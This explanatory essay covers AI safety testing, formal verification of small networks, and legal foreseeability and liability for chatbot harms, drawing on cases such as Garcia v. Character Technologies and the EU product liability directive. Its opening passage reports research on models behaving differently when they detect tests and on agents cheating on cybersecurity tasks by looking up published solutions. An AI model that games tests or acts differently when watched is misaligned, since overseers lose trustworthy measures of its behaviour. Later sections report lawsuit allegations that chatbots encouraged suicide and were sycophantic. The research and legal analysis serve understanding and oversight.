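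Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. OpenAI researchers found that when agents meet a warning or a restriction, they make worse decisions in tests than in real use, though one might expect models to behave better when tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models and found that all had lower success rates in safety tests than in comparable real use.

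In one set of experiments, telling an agent the purpose of a test shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Telling it only that it was in a test made no significant difference. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that may show the same effect. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34 to 7 percent. That line revealed something about the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test. A safety test can therefore give a rate of harmful outputs that is too high or too low, and a company needs data from real use to find out which.

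An agent can also score well on a test by looking up the answers. NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes agents that solve a test task with information that would not be available in real use. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports tests of 22 models on cybersecurity tasks, in which 37.1 percent of passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. The models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. If a medical chatbot with web search found the published answers to a dosing test, its score would reveal little about how it treats patients whose cases are unpublished.

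### Can a proof replace testing?

Tests check inputs one at a time. Formal verification instead tries to prove that a statement holds for every input in a region. A very small network shows how this works. It has two inputs and one neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂). ReLU is a common version of the simple rule that layers apply to their sums: it leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The difference is smallest when x₁ is at its lowest and x₂ at its highest, and largest in the opposite case:

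0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 ≤ x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

Both limits are positive, so ReLU does not change them, and the output must lie between 0.1 and 0.5. Two subtractions are enough to establish this for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region. If an output above 0.7 would be dangerous, this network is safe throughout the region.

The same method gives weaker results when a network has more neurons. If a second neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and the output is the second neuron minus the first, combining the two ranges gives limits of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. But both ReLU inputs are positive here, so the output is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The network is safe, but the calculation cannot rule out an output of 0.8 because it treats the neurons as varying independently.

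A program can improve the limits by cutting the region into pieces and checking each one.

| Pieces of the range of x₁ | Limits on the output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.15 to 0.65 |

Two pieces are enough to prove that the output never exceeds 0.7. Better programs also track how neurons depend on the same inputs, which in this example would give the exact answer without any cutting.

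Larger networks can have an enormous number of pieces, because each ReLU can either pass its number on or turn it into zero. If a program can't rule out either option for 300 neurons, it may have to check up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple statements about ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it in a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Particular networks, like the small example, can still be easy to check.

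Researchers compare their programs in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 programs and 3,618 problems. A program earns 10 points for correctly proving a problem's statement or finding an input that violates it, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

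The networks in the competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and the largest is an image classifier. The larger networks are included as challenges, and have not necessarily been proved safe by any program. One benchmark uses vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which have the same general design as most language models. A language model with 10 billion parameters is more than 100,000 times as large as these transformers.

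Some programs can handle larger networks by sampling inputs, but Ladner and colleagues note that this gives only probabilistic guarantees. It therefore matters again whether the sample resembles actual use. Rounding causes difficulties here too, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic. An output extremely close to a safety limit can fall on either side of it depending on the software.

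### Why "harmful" is hard to write as a formula

Even a much faster program would need a precise statement to prove. The competition includes small networks that take five numbers as input and help aircraft avoid collisions. Engineers can write a rule for these networks in terms of the numbers they receive and produce, such as "if another aircraft is closer than this distance and approaching faster than this speed, do not advise staying on course".

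The corresponding rule for the dosing case would be "if the user has kidney disease, do not recommend a dangerous dose". A formula for the first half would have to cover "weak kidneys", "my kidneys are at 30 percent", misspellings, other languages and a remark made 40 messages earlier. A formula for the second half would have to cover "two tablets every four hours" and "just follow the packet", and specify whether a warning at the end makes the reply safe. A company could train a second network to detect harmful replies and use its output in the formula. The proof would then cover only what the second network classifies as harmful, including its mistakes.

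A language model normally gives every possible token a probability above zero, so if the software draws from all of them, no one can prove that it will never output a dangerous dose. A proof would instead have to show that the total probability of a dangerous dose, across all the ways of writing it, stays below some limit. Software that discards unlikely tokens can exclude some outputs completely, but it selects tokens by probability rather than by danger, so it can still leave in dangerous outputs that are likely.

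Proof is more practical for a small part of a system. The company could make the chatbot pass every dosing question to an ordinary program. This program would collect the user's age, weight and kidney function and look up the highest safe dose in a table approved by doctors. Engineers could prove that it never returns a dose above the limit in the table. The proof would not cover the network, which still has to recognise dosing questions and repeat the program's answer correctly.

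## Is a harm legally foreseeable when the exact output is not?

A company that tests its chatbot well may know that the chatbot will give some users dangerous dosage advice, without knowing which users or what the replies will say. Judges dealt with this kind of partial foresight long before computers, in cases about fires, lamps and guns.

### Oil in a harbour and a lamp in a manhole

In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound*, a ship in Sydney Harbour, carelessly spilled furnace oil into the water. The oil drifted to a wharf where people were welding. Molten metal set fire to floating cotton waste, which lit the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf's slipways, as it did. In 1961 the Privy Council, a London court that then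 heard appeals from Australia, held that the foreseeable fouling did not make them liable for the fire, because a careless defendant is liable only for the kind of damage that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords held that a defendant can be liable for a foreseeable kind of injury even if it happens in an unforeseeable way. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went to explore, and a lamp fell into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, severely burning one of the boys, who was eight. He could recover damages because it was foreseeable that a lamp might burn a child, even though the explosion was unforeseeable.

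The harbour fire returned to the Privy Council in 1966, in a case brought by the owners of two damaged ships. This time the evidence showed that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have known that the oil could catch fire, though only in rare conditions. The operators lost because a reasonable person does not ignore a small risk of serious damage when avoiding it is easy, and stopping the spill would have cost nothing. So a company can't call a harm unforeseeable just because it is rare. The two rulings also show that the same accident can be foreseeable or not depending on what the claimant proves about the defendant's knowledge.

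### Which risk made the conduct careless?

American courts use several versions of this rule. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. In one of its examples, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless because the child might have shot someone. A broken toe is not part of that risk, so he isn't liable for it.

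The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. If a company failed to test the chatbot's answers about doses, the risk was that someone would take a harmful dose. A user who crashed his car while reading an answer could not base a claim on that failure, even though he would not have crashed without the answer.

Foreseeability also affects whether the company was careless at all. In a 1947 case about a barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the burden of a precaution with the loss it would be expected to prevent:

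failing to take the precaution is careless if burden < probability of harm × size of loss.

The safer version of the chatbot in the earlier example would prevent 210 dangerous replies per million dosing questions. Suppose one in ten of those replies would injure someone, with an average loss of $200,000. The expected saving is

210 × 0.1 × $200,000 = $4.2 million.

If the safer version costs $1 million, including the harm from its needless refusals, releasing the less safe version is careless by this test. The calculation requires a failure rate, but not a user's name or the exact words of a reply.

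### How broadly should a court describe the harm?

These rules leave open how broadly to describe a "kind" of harm. Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on that description, and each side will choose the one that helps its case.

| Description of the harm in the dosing case | Could a careful company have expected it? |
|---|---|
| A user suffers because of a wrong answer | Yes, but so could the maker of any chatbot |
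| A user with an illness takes a dose that is dangerous for people with that illness | Yes, if a careful company would have tested such questions |
| A user who writes "weak kidneys" instead of the medical term gets the standard adult dose | Perhaps, if testers knew that rewording can change the answer |
| This man gets this figure on this day | No |

In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), the result apparently depended on how the court described the harm. A cover slid into a vat of extremely hot liquid in an English factory. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but the heat changed the cover chemically, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal treated an eruption as different from a splash, and the worker lost. If the judges had described the harm as burns from the liquid, they could have followed *Hughes* and found for the worker.

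The Restatement's approach narrows the choice of description because it starts from what the defendant did wrong. If the company carelessly failed to test questions from people with illnesses, the second row of the table describes the risk, and the man's injury falls within it. The approach works less well when the alleged wrong is vague. If the claim is that the company released "an unpredictable system", almost any harm falls within the risk, and negligence becomes close to strict liability. The Restatement acknowledges that some cases have more than one plausible description and leaves those to the jury's common sense.

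The severity of an injury does not have to be foreseeable. Under the "thin skull" rule, a defendant who could have foreseen some bodily injury must pay for the full injury, even if the claimant was unusually fragile. The company could not avoid liability by showing that most people would have had only a stomach ache.

Some AI harms may be of a new kind. In 2024, a company that trained a model on insecure code would have had little reason to expect it to give malicious advice on other subjects. Betley and colleagues published that result in 2025, so a company that trains a model this way now will have trouble calling the resulting harm unforeseeable.

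### Do opaque models defeat the legal tests?

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argued that legal tests of intent and causation can fail when applied to opaque AI systems. Courts work out what people intended and expected from emails, memos, cross-examination and shared assumptions about how people behave. A system that learned from data provides no such evidence about its reasons. Even its creators may be unable to foresee which solutions it will find, so its behaviour reveals little about what they intended.

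His argument is strongest where the law requires intent. Market manipulation, for example, can require proof that a trader meant to influence prices. If a trading program learns by itself to place orders that move the market in its owner's favour, the owner may not have intended this or even known about it.

Bathaee rejects two common remedies, detailed transparency rules and strict liability. He expects the rules to burden new companies with costs, and he doubts that every kind of AI can be made more transparent. He opposes strict liability because, he argues, people who cannot foresee what a system will do cannot take precautions or decide how much financial risk to accept. He proposes a sliding scale instead. If AI only assists a human decision, the existing tests would still largely apply. If it acts on its own, liability would depend on how transparent the system is, what limits its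 creators or users placed on it, and how closely they monitored it.

The argument is less convincing for foreseeability than for intent. Creators often cannot foresee a specific output, but under *Hughes* they don't have to. The objection to strict liability has a similar weakness. An insurer doesn't know which house will burn down, yet it can set a premium from the share of houses that do. The objection still has some force for very rare harms, which are hard to forecast, and for harms that nobody has thought to measure.

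Under the sliding scale, a court hearing the dosing case would ask whether the company could trace its chatbot's replies, whether it restricted medical answers and whether it looked for harm after the release. A court would want most of that evidence in an ordinary negligence case too, so Bathaee's proposal may change less than his diagnosis suggests, at least for injuries caused by carelessness.

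### What a company knows about its system's tendencies

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, a 2026 draft, Rane starts from the same opacity but reaches a different conclusion. Judges have traditionally based foreseeability on common sense, meaning people's general experience of which situations are dangerous. Common sense works poorly for AI because AI fails in ways people don't expect. Developers could learn to predict these failures with enough time and money, but Rane argues that they currently have the least incentive to. She would make responsibility depend on how each party acted on what it knew about the system's tendencies.

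The tests by Kelly and colleagues support her premise about common sense, since models tended to do worst on the types of question that people found easy. A user therefore has little basis for guessing which of a chatbot's answers are wrong, though a developer can measure which types of question it tends to get wrong.

But courts in negligence cases also consider what a reasonable company would have known, because a rule based only on actual knowledge would reward companies for staying ignorant. If a careful developer would have tested dosing questions from people with kidney disease, a court can treat a company that never ran those tests as if it had seen the results.

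Rane would go further and have courts presume that AI behaves less predictably than people, and that developers should not use it where its decisions could seriously harm someone. A company could rebut these presumptions by publishing full analyses of its model's behaviour, or by showing that independent testers had tried the model on a representative sample of real uses. These presumptions would give companies a reason to test, but would also put AI at a disadvantage in medicine and driving even where it makes fewer mistakes than people, unless the company could afford the studies needed to prove that it does.

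A developer's own safety reports are often the best evidence of what it knew, but how much they prove depends on how specifically they describe the harm. A notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" shows only that the company expected some kind of error. An internal report that 20 of 600 replies to kidney patients were dangerous would show that it expected injuries like this man's. OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-4o, from August 2024, falls between these examples. It warned that users might come to rely on the model emotionally, and described testers who wrote to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. The report is good evidence that OpenAI foresaw dependence, but it leaves open whether OpenAI foresaw that dependence could contribute to a suicide.

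### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered such warnings in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, who killed himself in February 2024 at age 14. She alleges that he had become addicted to Character A.I., an app on which users talk to invented characters. The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge must assume that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the order does not establish what happened.

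The defendants argued that they owed the boy no duty, because they had no special relationship with him. Conway found no legal authority for Garcia's theory that the company's control over the app created such a relationship. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others", if they are in a position to control it. Garcia had repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew of the app's dangers, and Conway held that these allegations were enough.

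She did not ask whether anyone could have predicted a particular message. According to the complaint, the boy wrote in the last exchange that he could come home to the character, and the character encouraged him to. The same words would be harmless in a different conversation. Requiring the exact output to be foreseeable would have ended the case, even though the alleged danger lay in the relationship that the app encouraged.

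The order also shows how a company's internal warnings can be used against it. Garcia alleges that Character A.I. grew out of LaMDA, a language model the founders had developed at Google, and that Google employees had studied the dangers of such models to users. One concern was that people would read too much meaning into a program's text. To hold Google liable for aiding and abetting, Garcia has to show that it actually knew of the wrongdoing, not just that it should have known. Conway held that the internal reports, if they were as Garcia described, could support an inference of actual knowledge.

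In product liability law, courts generally don't treat ideas, words or information as products. Conway ruled that Character A.I. was a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from what it said, such as the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content.

This distinction could weaken the claim of the man in the dosing case, because his injury came directly from information. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after two readers ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The company would compare its chatbot's reply to the guide's contents. The man would have a better argument against the chatbot's design, such as the training that rewarded short, confident answers or the lack of any check for illnesses. He could also rely on negligence,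 which doesn't require a product.

At that stage, Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties later settled, so no jury tested the allegations and no appeals court reviewed the order. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman expected the ruling to encourage more lawsuits and warned that such early victories might give claimants false hope.

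### Does careful testing create liability?

If safety research can help prove that a company knew of a risk, its lawyers may prefer that the company not do the research. Whether that would be good advice depends on the alternatives.

| What the company did before release | Its likely position if a user sues for negligence |
|---|---|
| Found the fault and fixed it | The fault injures nobody, so there is no claim |
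| Tested with reasonable care and missed the fault | It has a good defence |
| Never ran an obvious test | It was careless if the test would probably have revealed the fault |
| Found the fault and released the system unchanged | The test report is strong evidence against it, and a jury may add punitive damages |

Testing is clearly worthwhile for faults that the company can fix cheaply, but it can create evidence against the company when faults are expensive or impossible to remove. A company that finds 50 faults and fixes 48 has documents about the other two. A competitor that never looked for faults has no such documents, so the evidence against the careful company may be stronger even if its product is safer.

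Not knowing about a flaw protects an AI company less than it protects the makers of many other products, because an expert can run the missing test years later if the company has kept the model. The expert could put 600 questions from kidney patients to the version that the man used and show the jury what the company would have found. The company could fairly reply that anyone can choose the right test after an injury, so the expert would also have to show that a careful developer would have thought of that test beforehand, for example because the leaflets for common painkillers warn about weak kidneys.

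Federal evidence rules generally prevent a claimant from using repairs made after an injury to prove negligence, partly so that companies are not afraid to make them. No general rule gives similar protection to tests run before an injury. Such a rule would encourage testing, but it would also hide the best evidence in cases where a company knew of a danger and ignored it. Rane prefers compulsory testing and disclosure, so that no company gains by avoiding them. A court could also treat documented reasons for accepting a remaining risk as evidence of care, since negligence law has never required a company to remove every danger it knows about.

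### The ChatGPT cases in California

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. According to their complaint, OpenAI's own monitoring software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody ended the conversations or alerted his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It says that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he broke its terms of use.

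If the allegation about the flags is true, the family could argue that the harm was foreseeable because OpenAI's software had identified the danger to one user while there was still time to act. They would not have to rely only on what OpenAI could have expected from millions of users before the release. OpenAI could reply that an automatic flag isn't the same as a person's knowledge, especially if the software also flags many users who are not in danger.

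On 3 February 2026, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California ordered that *Raine* and 11 similar lawsuits be handled together as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. OpenAI supported the coordination and the Raine family opposed it. The judge also paused the cases until a judge could be appointed to oversee them. His order was procedural, and he did not rule on foreseeability.

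The lawyers who asked for coordination allege that the dangers came from design choices, including a memory that stored intimate details, human-like expressions of empathy, and stronger sycophancy. This allegation fits the distinction in the *Garcia* order between an app and its words. It also makes foreseeability easier to prove, because the claimants have to show only that such features could foreseeably make vulnerable users dependent, not that OpenAI could have predicted any particular reply.

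*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 further complaints filed on 13 and 14 October, including eight by state attorneys general. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, and they cite whistleblowers and other insiders as evidence that it should have known of the dangers. A claim of deception depends on whether the company's statements were misleading, so a state may not need to show that anyone could have foreseen a particular person's injury. In November, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reported that the families in San Francisco did not yet know whether the company could be held legally responsible.

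Two other lawsuits in California resemble the dosing case. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy blame ChatGPT for designing a schedule to reduce the medication that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a man's allegation that bad medical advice made him delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Complaints don't prove their allegations, but a company that releases a chatbot after reading about such cases can hardly claim that nobody imagined this kind of harm.

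### "It could not have known what the shooter planned"

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded others at Florida State University. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the widow of Tiru Chabba, one of those killed, alleges that the accused, Phoenix Ikner, planned the attack over several months with information from ChatGPT. She claims that the conversations together would have led "any thinking human" to see that he was about to harm people. The complaint also lists designs she considers feasible and safer, such as software that looks for signs of danger across a user's conversations and passes serious cases to a person.

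OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has asked the federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plan and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) similarly argues that the chatbot seems to have given neutral information in answer to questions that did not obviously show murderous intent.

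OpenAI's argument is about one man's plan. If the court describes the harm more broadly, as an attack by a user who prepared for it with a chatbot, a careful company could have expected it. Someone else committed the crime, but under the Restatement, a defendant can still be liable if the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida used a broad description in *Garcia*, but *Joshi* is in a different federal district, where that order is not binding.

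The company has a better argument about what it could reasonably have done. Suppose that 1 in 10 million users is planning an attack, and that a program detects 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of everyone else. Among 500 million users, it would flag 45 who are planning attacks and about 500,000 who are not, so reviewers would have to read the private conversations of about 11,000 harmless users for each dangerous one. The widow can answer that months of increasingly specific messages are a much clearer sign than one question about guns, and that a program that looks for this pattern would raise fewer false alarms. Tests of such a program, along with the chat logs, could show who is right.

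The plaintiff may also have difficulty proving causation. If Ikner could easily have found the same information elsewhere, a refusal to answer might not have stopped him. Alerting the police might have, but she would then have to establish that OpenAI had a duty to alert them.

The suit also raises issues that do not depend on foreseeability. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the widow's reply to a First Amendment defence. Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, reports that another survivor filed a federal lawsuit in August.

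Florida itself has sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law, and a federal judge sent that case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The state also opened a criminal investigation after prosecutors read the gunman's chat logs (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*). Serious crimes usually require proof of a guilty state of mind, so Bathaee's argument about intent would carry more weight in a criminal case than in the widow's claim.

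### California bars the defence that "the AI did it"

A California law known as AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 and added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under the law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". This covers a hospital that uses a chatbot as well as the company that built the chatbot.

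The law does not make anyone liable. A claimant still has to prove every part of the claim, and the defendant keeps any other defences. The law expressly allows evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that another person or company was partly at fault.

In the dosing case, the company could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the chatbot chose the dose by itself. It could still argue that a careful company would not have expected this kind of harm, that a better-tested chatbot would have given the same reply, or that the man should have asked a pharmacist.

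The forbidden argument, that the system acted independently, may be hard to distinguish from the permitted one, that the harm was unforeseeable. "Nobody could have predicted what the system would do" can mean either. A judge could require the company to specify which kind of harm it failed to foresee and what it did to look for it. If the company can say only that its model is too complex to predict, it is in effect arguing that the system acted independently.

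## Can a claimant win when nobody can explain the defect?

California's law stops a company from blaming its AI system, but the injured person still has to prove a claim and may have no expert who can identify what went wrong in the network. Courts have faced the same difficulty in much simpler cases. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse in Liverpool and hit a man in the street. He could not show who had dropped it or how, but the judges found in his favour because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless.

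US courts still use this rule, called res ipsa loquitur (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"). In its traditional form, the claimant must show that such accidents do not ordinarily happen without negligence, that the defendant controlled whatever caused the injury, and that the claimant did not cause the accident. A jury may then infer negligence without knowing what the defendant did wrong, although most states don't require it to make that inference.

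Product liability law has a similar "malfunction" rule, in section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. A jury may infer that a product was defective, without knowing how, if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of something other than a defect present at the time of sale. In one of the Restatement's examples, the seat of a nearly new car suddenly collapses backwards while the driver waits at a red light, and she does not have to identify the part that broke.

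The reasoning can extend to software. In 2013 a federal judge in California ruled that a jury could hear a claim about a Toyota Camry that had sped up and crashed, even though the claimant's experts could not identify the exact software fault.

### Why a chatbot's answer may not speak for itself

A collapsed seat has obviously failed. In the dosing case, however, the chatbot answered the man's question fluently, and only someone who knew about kidney disease could have seen that the answer was wrong. The malfunction rule would fit better if the answer had been obviously unrelated to the question, such as telling him to take 40 tablets when he asked about train times.

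He would also have trouble showing that such replies ordinarily result from negligence or a defect, since even carefully tested chatbots give some wrong answers. Suppose a carelessly tested chatbot gives kidney patients the dangerous dose 3 percent of the time and a carefully tested one 0.9 percent. If patients put half of their questions to each kind, careless companies are responsible for

(0.5 × 3.0) / (0.5 × 3.0 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 77 percent

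of the dangerous replies. If only a tenth of the questions go to carelessly tested chatbots, the share is

(0.1 × 3.0) / (0.1 × 3.0 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 27 percent.

The screenshot is the same in both situations, so a jury cannot tell from the reply alone whether someone was probably careless. An expert would have to test many chatbots to find out. But testing this one would give the man direct evidence of how often it fails, and he would then hardly need the inference.

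The other conditions are easier to meet. The company runs the chatbot on its own servers, so it has control. The company could blame the vague phrase "weak kidneys", but under the malfunction rule another cause defeats the inference of a defect only if it was the sole cause of the harm.

### Is bad advice a defective product in the EU?

The European Union's new product liability directive gives claimants more help, because courts must sometimes presume what a claimant cannot prove. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December", would have left products launched on that day outside both the new directive and the old one. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May by changing the wording to "after 8 December". The new directive can also cover an older chatbot if the company later modifies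 it so much that it counts as a new product.

The directive covers products that a company supplies free in the course of its business, as many chatbots are. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. According to recital 13, AI systems are products even if people use them over the internet, but information is not a product.

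That exception could end the dosing case. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. In an expert opinion for the German parliament, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, Wagner (2026) concludes that the same applies when a chatbot gives grossly wrong medical advice, even if the advice damages someone's health. Rimkutė (2025), in *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, also thinks that the ruling survives under the new directive, but she describes it more narrowly, as covering harm caused solely by incorrect information in a medium such as a newspaper.

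The man can reasonably reply that Recital 13's examples of information (media files, e-books and source code) all exist before anyone opens them, while a chatbot generates its answer as it runs. Under the same recital, software can cause damage "through its execution". Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

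Wagner himself notes that *Krone* rested mainly on the distinction between products and services, which the new directive weakens by covering some digital services. He still wants to exclude information, because he thinks the concept of a defect is unsuited to balancing freedom of information against rights such as reputation and privacy. Information that gives a dangerous dose hardly raises that conflict. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide whether the directive covers information, and the man can use the directive's rules on evidence only if he wins this point.

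### From a plausible claim to a presumed defect

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The company must then hand over the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who attends a hearing. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understood form. Under Recital 42, that evidence includes documents the company has to create by compiling or classifying what it already has. The company could therefore have to produce a summary of its dosing tests, not just a million rows of results. The company can also ask for evidence, such as the rest of the man's conversations about his health.

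The directive does not give the claimant a right to evidence from third parties. If a cloud provider holds the only copy of a log, the claimant has to rely on national law to get it.

Under Article 10, he must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but a court must presume the defect if any of these applies:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires.
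- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. Recital 46 includes products that lack a legally required log.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

The rule on obvious malfunctions raises the same difficulty as the American one, since a plausible but wrong dose is not obvious in the way an exploding bottle is. The rule on safety requirements presumes a defect when a requirement is breached, but Article 7 already defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires. Wagner objects that a breach cannot both establish a defect and merely raise a presumption of one. Rimkutė proposes that a breach establishes a defect if it actually makes the product unsafe. Otherwise it raises only the presumption, and only if the requirement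 was meant to prevent the damage that occurred.

If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. According to Recital 47, courts should judge this consistency mainly from similar cases.

Article 10(4) is the provision most clearly relevant to neural networks. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if, even after disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them, especially because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant must still show that whatever the court is asked to presume is likely.

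Recital 48 names machine learning as a technology that can create such difficulties. Another of its examples is a causal link that would require the claimant to explain the "inner workings" of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that the difficulties exist, but does not have to prove them or explain which features of the system cause them. That explanation would take most of the expertise the claimant lacks.

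The directive does not quantify "likely". Recital 48 contrasts it with the usual national standard of proof, which often requires a high degree of probability.

### The dosing case with and without test results

Suppose two men receive the same dangerous advice from different chatbots. The first man's chatbot is still available, and his expert has tested it. The company that ran the second man's chatbot deleted the model and its logs before he complained.

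| Step | First man: screenshot and tests | Second man: screenshot only |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim plausible? | Yes. In 1,000 reruns of his conversation, the chatbot gave the dangerous dose 30 times | Perhaps. He has the screenshot and his hospital records |
| What does the company disclose? | Its test reports, training records and logs | A few old test reports, none about kidney disease |
| Must the court presume a defect because of missing evidence, a broken safety rule or an obvious malfunction? | Probably not | Probably not, unless the law required the company to keep the logs |
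| Is proof excessively difficult? | Probably, because it would mean explaining the network | Probably, for the same reason |
| Is a defect likely? | Yes, if the public is entitled to expect fewer such replies | Hard to show from one reply |
| Is the causal link likely, or the damage typical of the defect? | Yes. Kidney failure is a typical result of such a dose | The court may not reach this question |
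| Result | The company must rebut the presumptions | He probably loses |

Neither man can explain the network. The first can show a tendency, which can take the place of an explanation under Article 10(4). The second has evidence of only one output, and under Recital 48 he must still show that a defect is likely. His position is worse because the logs were deleted, and Article 9 covers only evidence at the company's disposal. National rules on destroying evidence might help him if the company expected a lawsuit.

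The first man still has to persuade the court that a 3 percent rate is too high. A competitor's safer chatbot would be useful evidence, but Article 7(3) prevents a court from finding a defect solely because a better product exists. The company cannot rely on a banner saying that its chatbot makes mistakes because, according to Recital 31, warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe.

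If the claimant wins, later claimants may find it easier to prove their cases. Recital 30 follows the EU court's pacemaker ruling, so proof that one product is defective can count against the rest of its production series. People who use the same version of a chatbot depend on the same parameters, so they have an even stronger argument than the pacemaker patients.

### What the company can do to rebut a presumption

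All these presumptions are rebuttable. The company could try to show that its failure rate for kidney patients is as low as the public can expect, that the man's disease would have destroyed his kidneys anyway, or that a safe chatbot would have given the same reply.

The burden of proof matters a great deal in the retraining example, where the safer version had only a 40 percent chance of preventing the reply this man received. That was too low for him to prove causation in an American court. In the EU, if he has established the defect and his injury is typical of it, the company has to prove that he would have received the dangerous dose anyway. The 60 percent chance of that might be enough in Ireland, where courts decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, but probably not under Germany's stricter standard.

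The presumptions therefore leave the company to do much of the work of explaining its network. It has some chance of rebutting them if it can rerun, retrain and trace the model, but it gives up its best means of rebuttal if it insists that nobody can understand the model.

### Could anyone have discovered the defect?

Under the development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e), the company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. According to Recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company knew. A small firm therefore can't defend itself by saying it never read the relevant research. But a rival's unpublished laboratory result would probably not count, because the firm had no access to it.

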